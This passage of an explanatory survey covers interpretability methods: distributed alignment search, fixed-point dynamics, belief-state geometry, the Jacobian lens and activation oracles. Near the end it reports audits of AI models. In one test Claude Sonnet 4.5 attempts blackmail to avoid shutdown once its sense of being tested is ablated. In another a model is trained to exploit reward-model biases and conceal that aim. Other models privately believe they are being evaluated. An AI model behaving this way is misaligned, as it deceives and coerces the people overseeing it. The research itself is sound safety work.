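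Part of the dispute is about which units are real. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusory direction in their toy network carries the signal in a rotated basis. They call such directions illusory in GPT-2 because they treat MLPs and attention heads as meaningful boundaries. Wu and colleagues see the toy network as copying its input in two ways at once, much as x − x + x does. The two groups overlap, since Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

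In Wu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the method found a variable that testing attention heads one at a time would have missed. A direction in the combined output of layer 8's heads scored about 48% for the position of the repeated name, while no single head scored above zero. The two heads that earlier work had credited with the signal scored less than 20% together, and the score kept rising as Wu and colleagues added the others.

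### Maps flexible enough to match anything

A rotation only describes the same activity along different axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if researchers allow any reversible map between activations and variables, including highly nonlinear ones. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

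- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because each input has its own hidden vector, so the vector identifies the input. A flexible enough map can therefore convert each vector into the values of the algorithm's variables for that input, with each value in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can send the new combination of values to a hidden vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect, but the map itself computes the algorithm's variables.

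Such maps are also easy to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences with the right name, and the algorithm's variable was the order in which the names appeared. The map scored 100% on untrained models of every size, with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

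In Geiger and colleagues' equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, but the more flexible nonlinear map scored close to perfect in every layer. A claim that a network holds a variable in one layer but not in another may therefore reflect only where a linear map can find it.

Restricting the map to rotations makes a match much more informative. For the largest Pythia model, the nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, while the rotation's score rose roughly as the model learned. But the restriction assumes that the network stores variables in linear subspaces, and some evidence suggests that networks store certain concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map may be. Even a rotation sometimes scored higher than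 the model's own accuracy on the task, so the rotation may have learned part of the task itself. Makelov and colleagues also found their MLP direction with a linear method, so using a linear map doesn't rule out dormant routes.

It also helps to run the same search on a network with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues did this, DAS stayed at chance on small networks but improved when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because there was more random structure to exploit. Another useful check is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with different names. This test can rule out a map that has memorised what to do with each name, because a variable for the order of the names should work for any names.

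### When several explanations pass

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation can fit the evidence. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks trained to compute Boolean functions, which take and return true or false. The networks were small enough that the researchers could enumerate every candidate explanation.

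A researcher can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, or can first propose an algorithm and then look for it in the activations, as with DAS. The study tried both orders, and neither led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places. The search was complete, so a better search could not have removed these alternatives. Learned dictionaries, by contrast, can differ between training runs because training finds different solutions.

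We can see how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Its four hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)  
h₂ = ReLU(b − a)  
h₃ = a + b  
h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and the network's answer is 1 if the output is above ¼. Of the 16 ways to keep some of the units and set the others to zero, six give the right answer on all four inputs.

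| Units kept | Output for (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| h₁, h₂, h₄ | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| h₁, h₃, h₄ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two smallest circuits share no units and suggest different algorithms. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ computes "a but not b, or b but not a", while the circuit of h₃ and h₄ computes "a or b, but not both". The second circuit can also be read in more than one way, since h₃ could stand for "a or b" or for the number of inputs that are 1. With the other two units held at zero, each circuit passes every possible swap test for its own algorithm. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't distinguish them either, because both have two units.

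### Stronger tests or several valid answers

One response is to demand stricter criteria. In the XOR network, we can do the swaps with all four units running. If we start with a = 1 and b = 0 and replace h₁ with its value when both inputs are 0, the first algorithm predicts an answer of 0, because neither of its conditions now holds. But h₃ still contributes ½, so the network's answer is 1. The network agrees with the algorithm on 13 of the 16 possible swaps of h₁, or 81%. The second algorithm also fails in the full network, because h₁ and h₂ can still supply the answer when a swap sets h₃ to zero.

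The stronger test correctly rejects both circuits as complete explanations, since the network computes XOR twice. But it doesn't identify a unique explanation. An algorithm whose only variable is "the answer" scores 100% if we swap along the direction of the output weights, (½, ½, ½, −1). That explanation is correct but almost uninformative, like the algorithm that returns the source's answer. A high score is informative only if the algorithm makes predictions about the intermediate steps that could easily be wrong.

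The other response is to accept several explanations as valid if each is good enough for its purpose. Either algorithm is good enough for predicting the XOR network's answers, but someone who tries to disable the function by removing h₁ and h₂ will fail because the other two units still compute it. The choice between two explanations therefore matters mainly when they predict different results for a change that somebody might make. Investigators of a large model can test only a tiny fraction of the possible changes, so they often won't know whether two explanations differ in this way.

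*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* argues for stronger inference rather than a single stronger score. It separates claims that interpretability researchers often conflate. A layer can contain information that the network does not use. A component can affect the answer without performing the operation a researcher attributes to it. Researchers can also know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. To establish what a component does, researchers should state its operation in advance and derive which later quantities an intervention should change, where and when they should change, and which should stay the same.

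Silencing parts of a network separately and then together can reveal redundancy, as in an experiment on mice that the paper describes. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area show activity that predicts it. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest two partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other, which neither result could have established alone. The same method would work for the XOR network, where removing either pair of units leaves the answers intact, but removing both makes the output zero on every input. In a large model, self-repair would complicate the results, and the investigator would first have to find the right pairs.

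The paper also recommends looking for what stays the same across training runs and model sizes, since the algorithm may be stable even when the components that carry it out are not. This would help rule out some candidate algorithms, but it can't guarantee a unique explanation, because several candidates that fit one network may fit the others too. The paper doesn't test its proposal experimentally, so nobody yet knows how many candidates its principles would rule out in a real language model.

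## Describing a population of neurons by its geometry and dynamics

Researchers using distributed alignment search still look for a place in the network that holds each variable. They can also describe a whole population of units without assigning a role to any individual unit. They treat the activations of N units at one moment as a point in N-dimensional space, and explain the network by the shape these points form and the paths they follow.

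This works most directly for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every step. The state of such a network can keep changing without new input, so an investigator can study where the state goes.

### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a simple way to do this. They keep the trained weights and the input fixed, and write F(x) for how fast the state x is then changing. They search for states that minimise

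q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

If q is zero, the state never changes and is a fixed point. If q is small, the state is a slow point, which hardly changes during the task. The search starts from many states that the network passes through while doing the task.

Near such a point x\*, even a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly:

F(x\* + δ) ≈ F(x\*) + F′(x\*) · δ

Here δ is a small displacement and F′(x\*) is a matrix of derivatives. A displacement along one eigenvector of this matrix grows, shrinks or persists independently of displacements along the others. If displacements shrink in every direction, the point attracts nearby states. If they grow in one direction and shrink in the rest, the point is a saddle, and states approach it from many sides and leave in one of two ways.

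In one experiment, a network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits and change each bit only when a pulse arrived on that bit's own input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse to test the role of one saddle, the network's state came closer to the saddle until a strong enough pulse sent it on to the new memory. This explanation of how the network switches memories doesn't refer to any single unit. But two of the fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use, so the search can also find structure that isn't needed for the task.

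### A running total in two units

Suppose a network has to add up a series of inputs u. It has two units, which change at each step as follows:

h₁ ← ½h₁ + ½h₂ + 2u  
h₂ ← ½h₁ + ½h₂

The total is the average of the two units. If the total is 3, the network rests at (3, 3). An input of 2 changes the state to (7, 3), whose average is 5, the correct total. One step later the state is (5, 5), where it stays until the next input.

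Without input, every state with h₁ = h₂ is a fixed point, so the fixed points form a line with one point for each possible total. A displacement along (1, 1) lasts forever, while one along (1, −1) disappears in a single step. Researchers call this a line attractor.

Neither unit holds the total alone. Just after the input, one unit is at 7 and the other at 3, but the total is 5. At rest, we can read the total from either unit, but each unit keeps only half of its own value and gets the rest from the other. If we hold h₂ at zero, h₁ falls from 5 to 2.5 and then to 1.25. If we set h₂ to zero only for a moment, the state goes from (5, 0) to (2.5, 2.5), and the network keeps half the total. We can predict this from the line, because only the part of (5, 0) along (1, 1) survives.

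Such a memory needs exact weights. If each ½ were 0.49, the total would shrink by 2% at every step, and (0, 0) would be the only fixed point. The line would still work as a memory for short periods, but we could find it only by searching for slow points.

Trained networks can work this way. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to average the last two pulses it had received, which requires remembering two numbers. The network formed a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points. Later studies found lines of this kind in networks trained on ordinary text. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports them across several architectures and datasets of reviews.

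However, a standard theorem guarantees that the linear approximation has the right qualitative behaviour only if every displacement grows or shrinks. Displacements along a line attractor do neither, so the theorem doesn't apply there. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) says this hasn't seemed to cause major problems in practice. Sussillo and Barak cautioned that they had deliberately chosen simple tasks, and that harder ones might need more dimensions.

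### Mixed selectivity

Single neurons in brains also often look disorderly. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to several aspects of a task at once, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues argue in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that this mixing is useful because it lets later neurons compute more functions from the same population.

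Suppose a later neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and should respond when exactly one of two conditions, p and q, is 1. The four combinations of p and q form a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Units that compute p + q and p − q don't help, because they only turn and stretch the square. A unit that computes pq helps because it lifts the corner where both conditions are 1 out of the plane. The later neuron can then compute p + q − 2pq, which is 1 when exactly one condition is 1 and 0 otherwise.

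Only nonlinear mixing adds dimensions in this way. It makes the population more flexible, but also harder to describe with a simple shape. It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing occurs in real brains. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas it compares.

### Low-rank networks

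Fixed points describe how a network's state moves, but not how the weights produce that movement. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, start from the weights instead. Their networks have random connections plus a structured part:

P(i, j) = mᵢnⱼ / N

For 1,000 units, this matrix has a million entries, but the 2,000 numbers in the vectors m and n determine all of them. The average input to unit i settles at

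μᵢ = κmᵢ + Iᵢ, where κ = (1/N) · sum over j of nⱼφⱼ

Here φⱼ is the average activity of unit j and Iᵢ is the external input to unit i. The structured part connects every unit to every other, but it affects them only through the single number κ. In a simulated network of 3,500 units, some units' responses rose, others fell and others went through several phases, while the population's activity stayed close to the plane that contains m and the external input. In Simon's terms, the units affect one another only in aggregate, so a coarse description is reliable even though no unit has a separate function.

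The two-unit memory is a network of this kind without the random part. Both m and n are (1, 1), and κ is the running total. If we change n to (2, 0), the network without input becomes

h₁ ← h₁  
h₂ ← h₁

The fixed points form the same line as before, but now the first unit holds the total alone and the second copies it. Silencing the second unit would destroy the memory in the original network but not in this one. We can infer m but not n from the shape of the resting activity, so we can't use that shape to tell which units maintain the memory.

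A network whose structured part is a sum of R such matrices has R collective variables. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that such a network can approximate any R-dimensional dynamics if its units fall into enough distinct populations.

Low rank also makes fixed points easier to find. If each unit is either off or linear, 20 units have over a million on-off patterns, each with its own linear dynamics. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) points out that only some of these patterns can occur in the subspace where the activity settles. If that subspace is a plane, 20 units divide it into at most 211 regions, each with one pattern. This smaller search gives some of the advantage of Simon's clicking safe, even though the units aren't separable. But researchers built these networks to be low-rank,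 and strong random connections can make a network's activity chaotic and high-dimensional.

### Counting characters on a curve

The activations of a transformer processing a fixed text can also form an informative shape, although the transformer doesn't settle over time as these networks do. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, without character counts or a stated width. To predict a line break, it has to track the length of the current line, compare it with earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

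The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the early residual stream for each character position in a line. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten learned features cover overlapping stretches of this curve, with two or three active at a time. The curve is a simpler description of the same activity than the features are.

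Bending the curve helps the model compare two counts. As a simplification, put character count i at angle iθ on a circle and line width k at angle kθ. An attention head can turn the first point by a further εθ and take the inner product of the two:

cos((k − i − ε)θ)

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If the counts lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as either count increased.

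Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do something similar. In the residual stream, the vectors for character counts and line widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head transforms them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head then attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases.

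Several heads also build the original count. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict it with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and those of 11 heads across two layers reach 0.97. Each first-layer head's output lies nearly on a straight line, so the curve appears only when the model adds the outputs.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced one count with another. In their example, the line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word was "aluminum". They changed the activation a to

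a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation at count c. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Ablating this subspace also had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

A further test used the account to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. Inserting it into the prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only moderate effects. This result is stronger evidence for the account of the heads than for the exact shape of the curve. The study is convincing because it combines evidence about the shape with interventions and an analysis of the weights, but it does not establish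 how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines.

### Belief states in transformers

Researchers in the line-breaking study found the curve and then explained it, whereas researchers working on belief states predict the shape before looking inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit symbols along the way. An ideal predictor can't see the hidden state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. Together, these probabilities are its belief state.

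One of these models, Mess3, has three states, A, B and C, each with a matching symbol. In the usual version, it stays in its current state 90% of the time and emits the symbol that matches its new state 85% of the time. If all three states are equally likely at first, an observer who sees the symbol A should assign a probability of 85% to state A and 7.5% to each of the others. If B comes next, the probabilities become about 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

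Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream in which the activations closely matched this fractal. The match improved during training and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences. In another process, where different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol, the geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

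*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several hidden processes run at once. Each token combined the outputs of five processes, with no sign of which part came from which process. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, compared with 10 for tracking the processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

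This is evidence that ordinary gradient descent can produce separate parts, although the parts are subspaces and not neurons. It doesn't refute Kumar and colleagues' result, because their network was trained on only one skull image, while these transformers were trained on many combinations of the five processes. When added noise made beliefs about the processes interdependent, the transformers still began with about 10 dimensions, but those trained with more noise later used more, which improved their predictions. A low-dimensional description therefore depends partly on the data. Tracking ten three-state processes separately takes 20 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 59,048.

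### Whether the network uses the geometry

Regression can find a belief in the activations even if the network never uses it. In November 2026, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the original Mess3 transformer. They compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Along each principal component, the fitted weight is

weight = (covariance with the belief) / (variance + λ/n)

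where n is the number of examples and λ is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the component that barely varies dominates. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.001.

The researchers then moved the activations to represent a different belief and compared the model's new predictions with the correct ones.

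| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression recovered the fractal almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the model. Ridge regression recovered a visibly distorted fractal, but changing the activations along its directions changed the predictions mostly as intended. So the transformer uses a representation of the belief, but the most accurate picture of the fractal comes from directions it hardly uses. Emneby and colleagues found the same contrast for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They chose the strength of the ridge penalty by how well the interventions worked, so regression alone would not have identified the better directions.

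A network can also contain beliefs without having learned to represent them. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) read beliefs from untrained transformers about as well as from trained ones, and at least as well from a plain list of the last four tokens. The paper studied different processes from Mess3, where training had clearly improved the match.

X also grouped the trained models' activations into four inferred states and swapped activations between sequences. Swaps between different states changed the predictions more than swaps within one state, by 0.227 when the symbols revealed the hidden state fairly clearly but by only 0.002 when they revealed little about it. Describing the activations with a few discrete states can therefore work for one dataset and fail for another, even when the models predict almost optimally on both.

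### Finding a shape without knowing the variable

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and activation patching alone, and made little progress. They were looking for a count along a single straight direction and hadn't yet separated the length of the current line from the width of the text. They found the right quantities through learned features. Automated descriptions of features may not be enough to find such quantities, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that these descriptions often miss what the features do in counting.

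*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used more realistic text, though the researchers still supplied the hidden variable. They steered a language model's writing according to a hidden sequence of states and trained transformers on the resulting text. The transformers learned the expected belief geometry. The states also formed a ring, but it wasn't the dominant shape in the activations, so someone who didn't know about the hidden sequence could easily have overlooked it.

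*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without choosing a variable first. It grouped autoencoder features that seemed to span such a shape and found 13 candidates. Features can form the right shape by chance, so Levinson also tested whether position within the shape helped to predict the text and whether changing that position steered the model. Only one candidate did well on both tests, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

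## Reading a whole activation state without naming its parts

Searching for belief-like shapes is hard when nobody knows which variable a network tracks. Other researchers turn a whole activation vector into words, or change the vector and watch how the model's behaviour changes. These methods don't require identifying which components produced the vector or which ones will use it, so researchers can apply them to a network however entangled its circuits are.

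### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest tool of this kind is a linear probe, a classifier that reads one concept from an activation vector h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Researchers fit w and b on activations from texts with and without the concept. A steering vector works in the other direction. In a common recipe, v is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and researchers add a multiple of v to the activation:

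h′ = h + αv

A negative α suppresses the concept.

A probe detects only the concept that someone thought to look for. It can also be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads, as with Emneby and colleagues' ordinary regression on the Mess3 transformer. Steering can mislead too, because it can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as with Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions.

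### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret what single neurons write. Anthropic researchers introduced the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as a way to read a whole activation vector without choosing a concept first. It lists the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

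A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at that position and at later ones. For small changes this relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers average the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

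W_U is the model's own matrix for converting its final vector into a score for every token. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, one matrix replaces all the layers after ℓ.

Averaging over prompts separates what a direction represents from how it is used on a particular prompt. Suppose strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 on most prompts and raises the score of "8" by 3, but only on the one prompt in 100 that asks about legs. The average effect is about 1 on "spider" and 0.03 on "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

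An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to intermediate layers, which amounts to assuming that J(ℓ) changes nothing. It works well in late layers, but its output becomes hard to read in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a matrix that predicts the model's output from each layer. On problems with an unspoken intermediate step, it tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

### Swapping a thought the model never voices

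Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, so researchers can also use the lens to edit an activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the activation contains 2 units of the spider vector and 0.5 of the ant vector, the swap is

2 · v(spider) + 0.5 · v(ant) + rest → 0.5 · v(spider) + 2 · v(ant) + rest

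Making this swap at every position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step, similar swaps made the expected new answer the top-ranked answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the vectors for the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the vectors for the answers themselves (8 for 6). If the spider vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The difference supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

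The J-lens vectors also seem to matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. The researchers built concept directions from average activations, without using the lens, and split each into a sum of 16 or 25 J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights and a remainder. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such short sums can produce. In one of two experiments, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it, and in the other it answered questions with an unspoken step.

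| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | New answer is the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the direction's variance in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. The results in the first column are less surprising than those in the second, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The questions with an unspoken step are better evidence that the model reasons with these directions, since the swapped concept never appears in the output.

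One vector can also serve several purposes. The same swap, replacing France with China, changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. If the model kept a separate copy of "France" for each question, its representation would be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, and one swap wouldn't change all three answers. But in tests on countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model's working representation of small numbers doesn't match the vectors for the corresponding tokens.

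### Processing outside the lens

The paper compares the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The comparison implies that much of the processing happens outside the J-space. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens also shows little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or to a flaw in the lens.

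Line breaking shows that a model can hold a variable and act on it even when the variable does not appear in the lens readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that a count represented on a curve in the residual stream controls line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

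The lens can also show a concept that the current task doesn't depend on. "Spanish" appeared in the readout whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" changed which language the model named and which famous author it picked, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce, gave a similar division. In the strongest version, accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell from almost perfect to near zero, while multiple-choice tests, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly suffered. This shows a separation of function between two kinds of processing, but the researchers found no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules.

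Even inside the J-space, a readout is a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate, and some readouts make no sense to anyone.

### From laboratory tests to audits

The researchers also used the lens to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express in its output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and has material for blackmailing the executive responsible. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the vectors for 28 such words and word fragments, the rate at which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

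The result shows that a test can conceal a bad tendency, but the explanation is less certain. Removing the vector for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model's later reasoning depends on what it has already written. The ablation may therefore have worked partly by changing what the model wrote rather than by changing an unstated belief.

The lens did well on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts even when the model was asked for 17 times 23, and they never appeared in readouts from a model without the hidden aim. The logit lens did not show either word.

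In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. Derivatives at some positions in the text are very noisy, which makes a plain average unreliable. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also borrows the R-lens's way of calculating derivatives. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* explains that the R-lens leaves the model's computation unchanged and calculates the derivatives with RelP, the approximation that Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons. This gives cleaner readouts in early layers. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it gives a fixed summary of effects that vary with context.

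The original lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and that increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made no real difference. But Anthropic used about 1,000 prompts and much larger models. How well a lens predicts the output is also a poor measure of whether it shows intermediate steps. Still, the result is a reason to test the lens on each new model before relying on it.

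### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An activation oracle describes activations in sentences instead of a list of words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) finetune a copy of the language model under study so that it accepts activation vectors as input. Researchers can then insert activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and ask, for example, whether the original model represents the user as lying.

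The training set had about a million examples. Some paired activations with conversations about them, some were yes-or-no classification tasks, and some required the oracle to predict the text before or after the point where the activations came from. Training took 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to finetuned versions of the same models, whose new knowledge or tendencies the oracles had never encountered in training. One such model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the oracle has to name the word. The researchers compared oracles with earlier techniques on four tasks. On all four, the best oracles did at least as well as every earlier technique that uses the model's internals, and on three they did at least as well as any earlier technique.

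Hidden traits make a better test than questions about the prompt because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. The oracle might correctly report that a user is sad even if the model under study had formed no such judgement. A trait that finetuning put into the weights need not appear in the text. Hints about a secret word do appear there, so a secret-word test should also measure how well a reader does with the text alone.

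The same paper improves the recipe with better training conversations, text written by the model itself, and activations from several layers and positions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses another recipe, which gives the oracle activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B for up to 2,048 tokens. More activations give an oracle more evidence about the model's state, but they also make it easier for the oracle to reconstruct the text.

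### Catching a fluent wrong answer

An oracle writes equally fluent sentences whether or not the activations support them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers Qwen3 oracles gave on safety tasks were too generic to check. An evaluation that counts only clear errors will miss such answers and overstate the oracle's accuracy. The paper also reports that the confidence an oracle stated in words gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct, at least when researchers had steered the oracle.

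One remedy is to draw several answers and keep them only if most agree. This filters out random guesses, because an oracle picking at random among ten secret words will give five matching answers only once in 10,000 attempts. But this check doesn't catch systematic errors, such as when an oracle has learned to give the same wrong word every time.

Changing the wording of the question can expose some of those. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" with the two options in both orders, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last. It compares the scores for the two words instead of using a free-text answer. The researchers also study a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait, which gives them something to check the oracle against.

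An oracle's omissions are also hard to interpret. If it doesn't mention deception, the model may not be deceptive, or the oracle may be unable to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in an activation from information an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles that finetuning has left with blind spots for particular concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a check into the training. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second uses only the description to rebuild the activation:

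h → description → ĥ

Reinforcement learning trains both models to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original activation h. If the activation comes from a text about chess and the description mentions only cooking, the second model should rebuild the wrong vector. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

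A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. It barely penalizes an invented detail that hardly changes the rebuilt vector, and two models trained together could come to use certain phrases as a private code. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given explanation, and that the describing model may hallucinate the thoughts that people want to monitor.

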